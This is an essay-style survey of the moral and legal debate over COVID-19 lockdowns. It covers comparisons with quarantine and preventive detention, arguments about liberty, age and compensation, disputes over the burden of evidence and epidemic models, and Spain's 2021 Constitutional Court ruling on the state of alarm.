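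In *On Incapacitating the Dangerous* (1981; first published 1979), the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman defended comparing civil preventive detention to quarantine and set out conditions under which such detention might be legitimate. The legal scholar Michael Louis Corrado is drawn both to the idea that detention is sometimes the only solution to a grave social problem and to the idea that it is never acceptable because it attacks freedom. He concludes that a person's freedom is an obstacle to a simple right to detain, though in a complicated way.

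*Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* (Thomas Douglas, 2019) gives the fullest comparison of quarantine with the detention of offenders who have already served all the punishment they deserve. Like people in quarantine, these offenders are confined without deserving it, to protect the public, and are usually capable of making their own decisions. Douglas considers six ways in which their detention might *always* be morally worse than quarantine and rejects them all. He leaves open whether it is typically worse.

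Four of the proposed differences are that preventive detention protects the public less than quarantine, makes its own predictions come true, carries more stigma and deepens inequality. Each may be right in many cases, but quarantine can have the same faults. It can make its own predictions come true, because healthy people may catch a disease from the infected people held with them. It can also add to stigma and inequality, since HIV is heavily stigmatized and tuberculosis is more common among prisoners, immigrants and homeless people. Quarantine may also do little to protect the public. Douglas gives the example of people who live where a pandemic is spreading but have had no close contact with anyone infected. He says that confining any one of them can be expected to do very little good, and a year later governments confined billions of such people.

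Another candidate is what people deserve. Criminal courts aren't supposed to impose more hardship than an offender deserves, and preventive detention does. But a person in quarantine usually deserves no hardship, and Douglas can find no good reason why desert should matter to a court and not to a health authority. Even if health officials can't investigate what each person deserves, they can reasonably assume that almost nobody in quarantine deserves to be there.

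The remaining issue is respect, which is probably what bothers most people. A predicted crime will happen only if the person chooses to commit it. Locking her up now assumes that she will choose badly, and treats her like one of the "beasts in a circus", a phrase Douglas quotes from the criminologist Andrew von Hirsch. An infection doesn't depend on her character in this way, so quarantine needn't insult her.

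Douglas thinks this difference is real in only some cases. Motorway barriers restrain drivers just as they would restrain animals, and nobody feels insulted. A tax office that watches the very rich more closely predicts that they will behave badly, and this doesn't seem disrespectful either. A state can also detain someone and try to reason with her, for example through therapy, which treats her as a person who can change her mind.

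Lockdown falls somewhere between quarantine and preventive detention, because nobody chooses to carry the virus unknowingly, but people do choose whether to visit their friends. A government that forbids these visits assumes that too many people would otherwise make them. Douglas suggests in *Infection control for third-party benefit* (2019) that where choices contribute to infection, the state should try persuasion before force. The British government did ask first, but only for a week, which was too short to learn much about how people would have behaved without an order.

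Three other differences help to explain why a chance of 1 in 500 might justify a lockdown but not detention for a predicted crime. The state can usually wait until someone commits a crime before detaining them, because the threat of punishment deters many people who know what they are doing. That threat can't deter someone from passing on a virus she doesn't know she has. Most crimes also don't multiply as infections do, where one case can lead to an average of two and a half more within a week. Finally, a lockdown that covers everybody doesn't accuse anyone, and the ministers who order it are supposed to live under it too, which gives them a reason to end it. They would have no such reason to end a law that detained only people with a certain psychological profile.

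Covering everybody, however, confines as many innocent people as possible. In the same article, Douglas imagines a quarantine of a whole neighbourhood that would have worked just as well if it had covered only the residents with a known infected contact, so it harms all the others for nothing. His real example is from San Francisco, where in 1900 the authorities quarantined an area with more than 10,000 residents to prevent an outbreak of plague. A federal court found the quarantine unreasonable, partly because it covered too many people and partly because officials enforced it only against Chinese residents. If a government can find a smaller group that would be enough, it can't justify confining the rest by saying that everybody shares the burden.

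### Basic liberties and the exception for disasters

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has criticised lockdowns on three grounds: costs and benefits, basic liberties, and the roles that different stages play in a human life. He orders these criticisms by how controversial he expects their assumptions to be.

The argument from basic liberties is that governments may not trade some freedoms for other goods, even to save lives. *Civil Liberties in a Lockdown*, a paper that is sceptical of the usual arguments for lockdown, lists freedoms that liberal societies already protect even when people die as a result. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion. Nobody has to donate bone marrow, even to a dying relative. An irreplaceable heart surgeon may retire early, even though some of her patients will die. Liberal states don't quarantine people during flu season, although flu kills tens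 of thousands of people a year in the United States.

Most of these examples are weak parallels to lockdown because the people in them don't endanger anyone else. The Jehovah's Witness risks only his own life, and the reluctant donor and the retiring surgeon only fail to rescue people. Someone who goes to a party with an undetected infection, however, may kill a person who would otherwise have lived. Flu is the one good parallel, since people infect and kill each other with it every winter and the state still lets them mix freely.

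Few liberals think liberty should take priority whatever the consequences. As the paper notes, even Robert Nozick, one of the strictest defenders of individual rights, was open to setting them aside to avoid a catastrophe, and John Rawls admitted that giving liberty absolute priority "cannot be strictly correct". Liberals can therefore accept an exception for disasters. The paper's exception covers a lockdown that is short, isn't a pretext for targeting particular groups, does far more good than harm, and achieves something no milder measure could. The paper expresses doubt that governments showed any of this in 2020. It argues that nearly every government adopted lockdowns on arguments too weak to support such wide agreement, but it doesn't claim that lockdowns were unjustified.

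### Would the same reasoning justify a ban on fast cars?

Politicians often gave a simpler reason. Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, said in March 2020 that the first order of business was "to save lives, period. Whatever it costs". *Civil Liberties in a Lockdown* describes what else would follow if he meant it. Governments would have to cut speed limits drastically. They would stop changing the clocks, because the change makes drivers more prone to accidents. They would close museums and spend the money on fighting malaria abroad. They might even adopt the economist Gordon Tullock's joke proposal to fit every steering wheel with a spike to make people drive carefully.

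Nobody, including people who say that life is priceless, wants to eliminate every risk of death whatever the sacrifice. The paper cites experiments by Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner, who found that people will trade away a supposedly sacred value when the probability or size of the harm is low enough. We accept road deaths to get places faster, and most of us would do so without knowing whether we would be among those killed.

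The paper raises the same problem for the idea that governments should simply defer to experts. Economists tend to support open borders and legal markets in human organs much more than the public does. But few people who wanted politicians to follow epidemiologists want them to follow economists on those questions.

These points succeed against Cuomo's slogan, but a supporter of lockdowns doesn't need it. She can say that road deaths are steady and familiar and that people can plan around them, while an epidemic can double in days and overwhelm the hospitals. She can therefore favour an emergency order without favouring a lower speed limit. But she has to say roughly how many deaths would make an epidemic an emergency, because "even one death is too many" would justify a lockdown every winter. If a bad flu season isn't a disaster and the half a million British deaths in Imperial College's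 worst case would have been, the threshold lies somewhere in between.

### Should only the old have stayed at home?

If the old were in most danger, perhaps only they should have stayed at home. Savulescu has defended this as a reasonable policy for some pandemics. Modelling by his group in 2020 suggested that restricting everyone over 50, while younger people mixed freely, would have saved more than 400,000 lives in the UK compared with doing nothing. A lockdown of all ages would have saved more. Savulescu calls it an open question whether governments could have kept the old apart from the young.

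His moral argument is that the restrictions would at least benefit the people they confined. A 70-year-old who stays at home gives up a lot of freedom but avoids a serious risk of death, while a 20-year-old gives up the same freedom and gains almost nothing. Confining the 20-year-old too, just to make everyone equal, would be what philosophers call levelling down, like blinding the sighted to make things fair for the blind.

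The comparison works only if her freedom makes no difference to anyone else, but she might infect somebody. The restrictions on her were meant to protect the people she might meet, and equality was at most a secondary reason. Savulescu credits the philosopher Frances Kamm with a sharp version of this objection, that confining the old is like locking up the likely victims of murder instead of the murderers. He doesn't have much of an answer, except that there may be further limits, such as human rights, on what a state can do to achieve a good result.

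Savulescu's second argument is that older people could harm others indirectly, because they were more likely to need a hospital bed and so to take it from someone else. If the state may restrict people for endangering others, this gives it a reason to restrict the old in particular. But the same reasoning seems to permit the state to ban smoking, skiing and overeating. Savulescu replies that we pay for a health service partly so that people can lead risky lives, and that using a bed becomes a reason for coercion only in an extreme emergency. Even so, it still seems odd to treat the person who falls ill as the threat, rather than the person who infected her.

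Another objection is that confining only the old is discriminatory. Men, obese people and some ethnic minorities were also at higher risk, and an argument from risk alone would confine them too. Savulescu agrees that this would be especially bad where a group's vulnerability results from past injustice. He thinks age is different, because everyone who lives long enough will be old. He also asks us to imagine a disease that kills 15% of the children it infects and hardly any old people. Society wouldn't hesitate to keep children at home, he says, and whether everyone else should stay at home too would depend on how well the children could be protected without a general lockdown. Many people who object to confining the old would probably agree, so they can't be objecting on the grounds that treating ages differently is always wrong.

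### Confining the young for the benefit of the old

Some students faced something closer to the opposite policy. In September 2020, restrictions effectively barred students at Manchester Metropolitan University from leaving their accommodation. The virus posed little danger to most of them, so the reason for confining them had to be that they might infect other people.

On the self-defence view, stopping the students from endangering others is a better reason to confine them than protecting them from themselves, since they are adults. A contractualist would still compare the students' complaints with those of older residents. The students lost their freedom just as many of them were leaving home for the first time. If a milder rule, such as keeping them out of crowded indoor places, would have left older residents only slightly worse off, the students had the stronger complaint.

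As Godfrey-Smith's appeal to the stages of life suggests, a year isn't worth the same at every age. Some things are difficult to do later, such as a first year at university or learning to read with a class of other six-year-olds. Counting a lockdown as the same number of months of inconvenience for everyone misses this. It can be equally true of the old, since an 85-year-old who spends a spring apart from her grandchildren may not have many years left to see them.

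Savulescu remarks that the old have been young, but the young have not been old. If each generation gives up some freedom to protect its elders and later receives the same protection, everyone is treated alike over a whole life. This is a good answer to the charge that age-based rules are like racist ones, but it is less convincing as an answer to people who were 19 in 2020. Their grandparents didn't spend their youth under lockdown, and nobody can promise that today's students will receive the same protection when they are 80.

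A rule that applies to everyone can still be unfair, because it burdens some people much more than others. Someone with a safe home and a job she can do from it loses less than someone who has neither. *Are national lockdowns justified?*, an essay in the Oxford Political Review, finds this uneven burden a stronger objection than the loss of freedom itself. It also considers a case of Scanlon's that counts against the objection. A city has to remove hazardous waste, and the removal will expose some residents to dangerous chemicals. If leaving the waste would be worse and the city warns people properly, those residents can't reasonably reject the plan, even though the risk falls on them. Similarly, the young couldn't reasonably reject a lockdown if every alternative was worse, but they could still ask why they should bear the burden alone.

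### What does society owe the people it confines?

When a government takes someone's land to build a railway, it normally pays her, even if the railway is a good idea. Her neighbours all benefit from it, and there is no reason she should bear the cost for them. The same reasoning applies to someone who loses a month's wages because she might have been carrying a virus.

Douglas argues that quarantine is less objectionable when the state compensates people for inconvenience, disruption and lost earnings. Two complaints against quarantine, that it deepens inequality and that it imposes undeserved hardship, depend on its leaving people worse off, so better compensation weakens them. He cites Schoeman among those who think that people in quarantine should be compensated, and suggests that the same might be owed to people in preventive detention. Savulescu also mentions financial compensation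 for groups that the state restricts while others go free.

In an ordinary quarantine, a few people are confined and everyone else benefits, so it is clear that everyone else should compensate them through taxes. In a lockdown, nearly everyone is confined and gets some protection, so a flat payment to all would come from the same people who received it. But the gains and losses were very unequal, so people who gained a lot or lost little could compensate those who lost a lot. The Oxford Political Review essay argues that most of the losses went uncompensated, and that the young will also have to repay much of what governments borrowed. It suggests a wealth tax, which would fall mainly on people who came through the crisis comfortably. Since older people tend to be richer, some of the money would come from the generation that the lockdown did most to protect. A tax on wealth seems fairer than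 a tax on age, because many old people are poor.

Douglas claims only that compensation makes confinement less problematic. Money can replace lost wages, but not a missed funeral or term at school. It also can't make an unnecessary lockdown acceptable, just as paying detainees wouldn't entitle the police to lock up whomever they liked. But compensation might make governments more careful. A stay-at-home order costs the treasury relatively little if households absorb their own losses, so ministers can easily underestimate the burden. If they had to pay for every week of confinement, they would have a reason to measure that burden and to look harder for people they could safely let out.

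## How much evidence did governments need before acting?

When ministers told people to stay at home in March 2020, they had only rough estimates of how deadly the virus was and how many people had it, and they knew little about how well a lockdown would work. Some philosophers think this was too little evidence to act on, while others think waiting for better evidence would have been the bigger mistake.

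A simple calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose that a lockdown costs C whether or not it turns out to be needed, and that it prevents harm of D if it is needed. If p is the probability that it is needed, the expected benefit exceeds the cost when p × D > C, or in other words when

p > C ÷ D

If three weeks of lockdown did 1 unit of harm, and would prevent 20 units if it were needed, a 5% chance that it was needed would be enough to justify it. Someone who thinks that losing liberty is worse than the measurable harms suggest could count the lockdown's harm as 3 units, which would raise the required probability to 15%.

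These numbers are invented, and in March 2020 nobody had reliable estimates of any of the three quantities. When evidence is that weak, the decision depends largely on who has to prove their case. The government can't impose a lockdown if it has to prove that one is needed, but it can if opponents have to prove that carrying on as usual is safe.

### Is a lockdown like imprisoning a suspect?

Brennan, Surprenant and Winsberg (2020), in *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis*, put the burden of proof on the government. They accept that a lockdown can be justified in theory, but argue that governments had not done what was needed to justify theirs, either when they imposed them or by the time the paper was posted on 20 May 2020, about two months after the first European lockdowns.

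The three philosophers compare a lockdown to a criminal conviction. A state may not imprison somebody without good evidence of guilt, and they think it also needs good evidence before it takes away a whole population's freedom to move and meet. According to a longer summary on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2020), their case is that the data and models were poor and the stakes were extremely high, especially for people in extreme poverty. They don't say exactly how much evidence would have been enough, because any precise threshold would be controversial, but they say that governments fell below every plausible one.

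The three philosophers accept that releasing a murderer is also a high-stakes decision, and that letting a virus spread is too. If only consequences mattered, they say, the information available was too poor to justify either closing down or staying open. But liberals treat freedom as "the default from which departures must be justified", and they want a stronger justification for a greater restriction.

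The comparison with a trial leaves out the harm caused by delay. A court that waits a month for a forensic report usually reaches a better verdict, and the crime doesn't get any worse in the meantime. But an epidemic grows while a government waits for proof. With the starting values in Imperial College's Report 9 (an R of 2.4 and 6.5 days per round of infection), three weeks of waiting would mean about seventeen times as many new infections a day, if nobody changed their behaviour.

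### Were the facts right?

Van Basshuysen and White check the factual claims and mostly don't challenge the liberal standard. They argue that the case against lockdowns rests on errors, without arguing that lockdowns were justified.

They first dispute the claim that the models were too pessimistic. The critics had cited an early World Health Organization fatality rate of 3.4% as an example of bad data. That figure was the share of *reported cases* who died, and the Imperial team didn't use it. The critics had also pointed to a model that predicted more than 15,000 deaths in Sweden by the end of April 2020, even under strict suppression. That was a separate model that used some of Imperial's inputs. Imperial's worst projection for its strictest policy was 48,000 deaths over two years in the UK, which has nearly seven times as many people as Sweden.

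This defence applies to Report 9 but not to every model governments used. Van Basshuysen and White concede that the forecasts of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, had no epidemiological basis and predicted badly. A government that relied only on those forecasts might well have had no justification for restricting anyone.

The critics had also argued that epidemiologists tend to overpredict, because people will blame them more for failing to foresee deaths than for predicting deaths that never happen. They cited early fatality estimates for swine flu, bird flu and MERS (another coronavirus disease), which turned out too high. But doctors find the sickest patients first, which makes almost any new disease look deadlier than it is. The studies the critics cited give this same explanation.

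The charge of bias against Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, is weaker. Critics said his group had predicted about 136,000 human cases of mad cow disease, when fewer than 200 people died, but the group had said the data were consistent with anything from 63 to 136,000 cases. Critics also blamed Ferguson for a forecast of up to 150 million deaths from bird flu, but that number came from David Nabarro, a United Nations official. These corrections remove the evidence for bias, but epidemiologists may still have an incentive to err on the high side. Even an honest range can mislead, because a journalist or a frightened minister may remember only the higher number.

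The critics had written that they could find no published, peer-reviewed paper showing that lockdowns work. Van Basshuysen and White list twelve papers. They grant that some came out later, but at least two were peer-reviewed and available by early May 2020. They also defend a study by Friedson and colleagues that compared California with a "synthetic California", a weighted mix of states that locked down later or not at all. The study estimated that the lockdown order prevented between 125.5 and 219.7 cases per 100,000 people and up to 1,661 deaths.

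The critics had objected that deaths in the two Californias diverged within a week of the order, too soon for it to be the cause. Van Basshuysen and White reply that people may already have been keeping their distance, and that a more cautious version of the study allows no gap in deaths for the first thirteen days. But the first reply also supports the critics, because if Californians were keeping their distance before the order, their own caution may explain some of the later gap.

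The critics' weakest claim was that deaths from layoffs "might already be in the same ballpark" as deaths from the virus. They took it from a LinkedIn article, whose worst scenario assumed 47 million unemployed Americans and projected 84,872 extra deaths from suicide and overdose. That was still only 63% of the COVID-19 deaths then projected by early August. American unemployment had peaked at 23.1 million, about half of what the scenario assumed.

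### What the reply changed

Winsberg, Brennan and Surprenant replied in *This Paper Attacks a Strawman but the Strawman Wins* (2021) that van Basshuysen and White had misread them, and that the objections failed even against the misreading. As van Basshuysen and White describe the reply, the three philosophers had claimed only that governments didn't meet their duty to have good evidence, not that the lockdowns were unjustified.

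The two claims are different, because a government could have been right to lock down and still wrong to do it on the evidence it had. Similarly, a jury that convicts a guilty man by tossing a coin reaches the right verdict but fails in its duty. But this distinction makes the original paper less useful to anyone who opposed the lockdowns, since the paper leaves open whether governments should have done anything else.

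In their addendum, *The Epistemic Duties of Philosophers*, van Basshuysen and White (2021) say that they were misread too. They had discussed only studies from before May 2020 because they were testing a claim about what evidence existed at that time. They agree that lockdowns did devastating harm, particularly to the poor, and object only to supporting that point with false claims.

They also find new mistakes in the reply. To show that Report 9 was too pessimistic about Florida, its critics took 6.7% of the 2.2 million deaths projected for the United States, or about 147,000. But that projection assumed that nobody would change their behaviour. For Sweden, the critics used numbers from a different model, published in a later Imperial report.

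The fact-check succeeds on most points, but evidence can be better than the critics claimed and still not be good enough, as van Basshuysen and White acknowledge. They also doubt that the standard of evidence for ordinary times applies in an emergency, though they don't argue this at length.

### Does urgency lower the standard?

White and colleagues argue that a government may restrict liberty on uncertain evidence if people's ordinary behaviour both puts others at unacceptable risk and creates a danger so close that waiting would make it impossible to prevent.

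The test for the first condition comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Under this test, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving passes, because each of us accepts danger from other drivers and gets to drive in return. Mixing freely in an ordinary winter probably passes too.

In March 2020 the exchange seemed less fair. An 80-year-old who was afraid to go out got little from everyone's freedom to mix, and even buying groceries had become more dangerous for her. Full hospitals would also have put people of all ages at risk. Hansson's test clearly shows why carrying on as usual was unfair to her, but not that governments should have confined 20-year-olds, who got little from the lockdown in return.

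Jason Brennan, one of the critics, had already accepted the use of force against people who might be harmless. In 2018, he imagined astronauts who travel to an unexplored planet, drink the water, come home a day later and refuse quarantine. Nobody knows whether they have caught anything, but Brennan thinks it right to quarantine them by force. White and colleagues point out that this example supports quarantine more directly than lockdown, since the astronauts have done something that distinguishes them from other people. The example still counts against the idea that the state must always know how large a risk is before it confines anybody.

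The second condition, urgency, explains why the standard of evidence might be lower. The philosopher Tom Sorell observes that high stakes normally call for longer and more careful deliberation, but that a sudden emergency leaves no time for it. White and colleagues therefore adjust the critics' analogy, comparing the first lockdown to holding a suspect for 24 hours while the police gather evidence. That can be reasonable even when the existing evidence is far too weak for a conviction.

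The British government had some evidence. In late February, its Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) noted that measures in Wuhan, Hong Kong and Singapore might have brought R down to 1. It warned that without action the National Health Service could not meet demand. In early March, researchers studying passengers on a cruise ship and on flights out of Wuhan estimated that 0.66% of infected people died, well above the rate in recent flu pandemics. On 18 March, SAGE estimated that Britain was two to four weeks behind Italy, whose hospitals were close to collapse.

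Governments had much less evidence about the harm a lockdown would do. White and colleagues give reasons to expect that the harm would be tolerable at first. Businesses were already closing and people were already losing their jobs before the order, governments could reduce the harm with loans and benefits, and they could lift the restrictions if the damage proved too great. These expectations are reasonable for a rich country, but White and colleagues don't extend them to countries where a lockdown might itself cause a health disaster.

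One worry is that governments can create the urgency that excuses them. If ministers waste six weeks, they will have no time left to deliberate. White and colleagues reply that a government can be at fault for failing to prepare and still be right to lock down once it is unprepared. That is fair to the ministers, but it does little for the people they confined, who suffered for somebody else's failure.

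### Can a government act on a model with little data behind it?

In March 2020, modellers had to guess some of their inputs, and nobody had yet checked their models against the epidemic. One group of epidemiologists argued that modellers should test such models properly before giving policymakers the results. The economist John Cochrane called the simplest models "completely and totally wrong", because they ignored how people change their behaviour when they are afraid.

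White and colleagues reply that a model can be too rough for one purpose and good enough for another. A minister deciding how many intensive care beds to build needs a fairly exact number, but one choosing between slowing the epidemic and stopping its growth needs to know which policy would overwhelm the hospitals. Report 9 projected that under the milder policy, peak demand would be at least eight times the number of critical care beds. Even if that was four times too high, hospitals would still have needed at least twice the beds they had.

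A later study by Edeling and colleagues supports this use of the model. It found that the results depended mainly on three inputs: how long people carry the virus before they become infectious, how soon sick people start to isolate, and how much distancing reduces contact. Changing those inputs was very unlikely to change the order of magnitude of the results. That is some reassurance, though results of the same order of magnitude can still differ several-fold. If the model predicted demand at eight times capacity, demand would still exceed capacity if that prediction were four times too high, but not if it were nine times too high.

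Varying a model's inputs also doesn't show what the model leaves out. Many of the models left out the precautions people take without being told to. If those precautions had been strong enough, a milder policy might have kept hospitals within their limits, and Cochrane's complaint would matter even to a minister who wanted only a rough answer. Leaving them out was reasonable in a deliberate worst case, such as the projection of half a million British deaths, but it is harder to defend in support of a claim that only suppression would be enough.

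### When the worst cases dominate the average

Some writers thought governments should act before they had any useful forecast. On 26 January 2020, three days after the Wuhan lockdown began, *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* (Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, 2020) described the spread of the virus as an extreme "fat-tailed" process, because people and places had become so closely connected.

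A quantity is fat-tailed if extreme values are rare but not nearly as rare as they would be for something like height. Men who are taller than 2 metres are on average only a few centimetres taller than that. Fat-tailed quantities have no such limit. In the standard example, the Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to 1 ÷ x^α, and the average of all the cases above a threshold u is

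u × α ÷ (α − 1)

If α is 3, the average is one and a half times the threshold. If α is 1.1, it is eleven times the threshold, so epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people would kill 1.1 million on average. As α falls towards 1, the average grows without limit. (No real epidemic can kill more people than there are.)

A forecaster can be right about almost every outbreak and still be no help in deciding how much to prepare. Suppose that of 1,000 outbreaks of new diseases, 990 kill a thousand people each and 10 kill ten million each. The average is about 101,000 deaths per outbreak, and the ten worst outbreaks account for 99% of all the deaths. Someone who predicts a thousand deaths every time will be right about 990 outbreaks but will miss all ten of the worst.

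Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who co-wrote the note, and John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford, later debated what this meant for COVID-19. Ioannidis argued that forecasts of deaths and hospital demand had failed badly, often because they were much too high, and that acting on them could do great harm. Taleb thought it was a mistake to ask for a single predicted number. He argued that when the worst cases dominate the average, failed forecasts show how uncertain we are, and that uncertainty about a possible catastrophe is a reason for more caution.

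Ioannidis is right that an unsupported forecast isn't evidence, however frightening it is, but a failed forecast doesn't show that the virus was safe either. The two also disagreed less about the first lockdown than their argument suggests. White and colleagues quote Ioannidis as saying in May 2020 that lockdown was justified "as an initial response, given what little we knew".

The argument for acting early is a form of the precautionary principle, the view that a threat of grave harm can justify action before the evidence for it is conclusive. Its premises are roughly these:

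1. A new virus that spreads easily might do so much harm that this possibility accounts for most of the expected harm, even if it is unlikely.
2. Infections multiply, so by the time the data show whether the worst is coming, it may be too late to prevent it.
3. Restricting contact early costs far less than the worst case, and a government can lift the restrictions if the danger turns out to be small.
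4. Governments should therefore restrict contact before the evidence is conclusive.

The first premise was strongest in January, when the fatality rate might have been 0.1% or 10%. By mid-March, early estimates had made the most extreme possibilities much less plausible. They had also made a very bad outcome likely rather than remote, so governments could rely mostly on ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

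January was also when precaution would have burdened people least, since buying tests and protective equipment restricts nobody. Britain had stocked up for a flu pandemic, and White and colleagues note that it had too little protective equipment, much of it the wrong kind. Anyone who accepts the precautionary argument should probably be more critical of what governments failed to do in January and February than of what they did in late March.

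### Do lockdowns have worst cases too?

The most doubtful premise is the third, that the harm from restrictions is limited and reversible while the harm from the virus may be neither. In *Covid Heterodoxy in Three Layers*, Godfrey-Smith (2021) says that policymakers judged the virus by its worst case but lockdown by a rather optimistic scenario, in which people would adjust and then "build back better", and he calls this simply an error.

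The worst outcomes of lockdown he considers include a general breakdown of social order and a permanent widening of the gap between rich and poor children. He imagines a disadvantaged 13-year-old who loses more than a year of school while luckier children get ahead. He doesn't claim that these outcomes are likely, but he argues that if a small chance of disaster counts in favor of lockdown, it must also count against it, even when the disaster would take ten years to arrive and would be hard to trace to its cause. He suspects that the worst cases that drove policy were the ones today's politicians might be blamed for.

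Godfrey-Smith is right that the same rule should apply to locking down and to refusing to lock down. If any possible catastrophe were enough to forbid a policy, the precautionary principle would forbid both and be useless. But infections can double within a week, while the losses from a closed school mostly build up day by day, so a government has longer to notice them and reopen it. Economic and political crises can spread from place to place, much as infections do, but they usually take more than a few weeks of closure to start.

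Godfrey-Smith more or less agrees about the timing. He thinks that in the developed democracies he is writing about, a lockdown has a significant worst case if it lasts for months, but not if it lasts a few weeks. He also denies that lockdowns are easy to reverse. In practice, he says, they "become a trap", because governments extend them and impose them again whenever infections rise.

Elsewhere, even a few weeks of lockdown might be too long. A family in Delhi that buys food with each day's wages can't wait three weeks for the government to learn more, because they could run out of food before the virus does them serious harm.

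### How the burden of proof shifts

The precautionary argument and the comparison with 24-hour detention both support a short lockdown much better than a long one. In the calculation at the start of this section, a three-week lockdown did 1 unit of harm and might prevent 20. If a lockdown of many months did 15 units of harm to prevent the same 20, the probability required to justify it would rise from 5% to 75%. For someone who gives the loss of liberty triple weight, the 15 units would become 45, more than the harm prevented, and no evidence that the lockdown was needed could justify it.

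A government's ignorance is also more excusable at the start of an epidemic. A few weeks of lockdown gives scientists time to find out how deadly the virus is, who is most at risk and which meeting places contribute most to its spread. After that, the government's decisions should be judged against what it has learned and what it could have learned. White and colleagues say that governments that act on thin evidence must keep gathering more, revise their policies and look for less burdensome ways to control the epidemic. They suggest that aggressive digital contact tracing might have been better than continued lockdowns.

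The police analogy also implies that a deadline protects people only if those who renew the order ask for better evidence each time. The law limits how long officers may hold someone without charge, and officers can't restart that period whenever they like. Spain's decree was limited to fifteen days, but parliament extended it six times.

In *Rethinking the Ethics of the Covid-19 Pandemic Lockdowns* (Hastings Center Report, 2023), the doctors Daniel Miller and Alvin Moss argue that the burden of proof falls on anyone who proposes another extended lockdown, meaning one that lasts several months or longer. That person would need high-quality evidence that the benefit would *substantially* exceed the harm, because extended lockdowns are now known to cause severe harm to many vulnerable people. In their view, supporters of extended lockdowns took too little account of the effects on mental illness,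 education, work and existing inequalities, and set aside the rule of least restrictive means.

This demanding standard makes sense as a default for long restrictions, but following it rigidly could stop a government from acting when the facts change. A more dangerous variant can make old estimates useless and return governments to some of the uncertainty of the first weeks. A vaccine that is two months away makes two more months of restrictions more valuable, because people who avoid infection until then may avoid it altogether. In either case, the government could give a specific reason for acting and say when it expected that reason to no longer apply.

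People can also disagree about what months of data show. In *COVID-19* (2021), the intensive care doctor Ari Joffe explains why he stopped supporting lockdowns as information came in. One reason is a median infection fatality rate of 0.23%, far below Imperial's estimate of 0.9%. Godfrey-Smith, who also opposes lockdowns, gives a range of about 0.25% to 1% for Western democracies. A government with many elderly citizens had little reason to plan around 0.23%. In March 2020 it had to rely on an estimate based on passengers from a cruise ship and a few flights out of Wuhan, but after a year it could use one for its own population.

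## Who had the legal power to confine a whole population?

A government must have the legal power to order a lockdown, even when it has good evidence that one is needed. In 2020 that power usually came from laws that parliaments had passed for other dangers, such as a patient with tuberculosis who refuses treatment, a contaminated restaurant or a flood. Many people who went to court therefore argued, without disputing the science, that the minister or official who confined them had no authority to confine everybody, or had the authority but used it wrongly. Whether the restrictions were proportionate or discriminatory was a separate question.

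### Spain: limiting a right or suspending it

Spain's constitution provides three emergency powers. The gravest, the state of siege, is for attacks on the country's sovereignty or constitutional order, and nobody proposed it for the pandemic. The government declared a state of alarm, and the differences between that and the third power, the state of exception, decided the court case over the lockdown. The table draws on the constitution and on the Tribunal Constitucional's *Sentencia 148/2021* (2021), the Constitutional Court's main ruling on the lockdown.

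| | State of alarm | State of exception |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The government, which then informs Congress | The government, once Congress has authorised it |
| Time limit | 15 days, which Congress can extend | 30 days, which Congress can extend by another 30 |
| Effect on rights | Can limit them | Can suspend some of them |
| Grounds in the 1981 law on emergencies | Disasters, epidemics, shortages | Grave disruption of rights, institutions, essential services or public order |

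On 28 April 2020, more than fifty members of parliament from Vox, a far-right party, challenged the government's decree. They accepted that the epidemic justified a state of alarm and that some of the measures were quite possibly necessary. But they argued that an order keeping everyone at home suspended freedom of movement, which the government could do only under a state of exception.

On 14 July 2021 the court agreed with them by six votes to five. The majority asked first whether the 1981 law provided for such a measure, then whether the measure went so far that it suspended the right, and only after that whether it was proportionate. They found that the law did provide for the order, at least in the abstract, because it lets a government limit movement at particular times and places or attach conditions to it. But they also found that the order went far enough to suspend the right.

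According to the Tribunal Constitucional, a suspension is a limitation that makes a right cease for a time, while other limitations only narrow it. Freedom of movement means that people may be in the street for their own purposes without explaining themselves to the authorities. Under the decree, people had to stay in unless an exception applied, and the police could ask anyone outside to justify being there. Because the ban covered everyone, everywhere, at all times, the majority concluded that the right had temporarily ceased to exist. It concluded the same about the right to choose where to live, because the decree let people return to their usual home but not move to a new one.

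The majority treated the closure of shops and restaurants as a very intense limitation of a right rather than a suspension. The closure applied only to some kinds of business, and restaurants could still deliver. But the rule for shops, much like the rule for people, was a broad ban followed by a list of exceptions, so it isn't obvious why only the rule for people suspended a right.

The judges annulled the paragraphs that restricted movement on foot and by car, along with the interior minister's power to close roads. They also struck out a few words that let the health minister change or widen the business closures without reporting to Congress. They upheld the closure of schools and the limits on worship. They said the decree left the right to demonstrate intact, because it didn't mention that right and officials could ban a particular protest only for good reasons.

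By then the lockdown had been over for a year, so the ruling mattered mainly to people who had been fined, who could ask for a review. Nobody could claim damages merely because the order was unconstitutional, and the court refused to reopen most other past decisions. One reason it gave for limiting redress was that the suspension had affected the population in general, so favouring individual claimants would violate the principle of equality.

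### How the Spanish dissenters won in the end

The court's president, Juan José González Rivas, was one of the five dissenters. He argued that a right is suspended only when the authority entitled to suspend it formally declares that it is doing so. Nobody had declared a suspension of freedom of movement, so the right was still in force, and the court should have asked whether the limits on it were proportionate. He thought they were, because the order was temporary, its list of exceptions was open-ended, and no milder measure would have been enough. He also pointed out that the 1981 law names epidemics as a ground for a state of alarm, so the government had used the power that parliament created for the purpose.

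The majority replied that the lawmakers of 1981 could not have foreseen an epidemic on this scale. It also cited 2010, when the government used a state of alarm to end a walkout by air traffic controllers and put them under military law. That was a labour dispute, so the old distinction between natural disasters and political crises had already blurred. Teruel Lozano (2021), in *Emergency Law in Spain*, calls the court's new approach "gradualist" because it distinguishes emergency powers more by the gravity of the situation than by its cause. The court ruled on which state the government should have declared, although the claimants hadn't raised that question, as the case-law database Covid-19 Litigation notes in *Spain, Constitutional Court, 14 July 2021, Sentencia 148/2021*.

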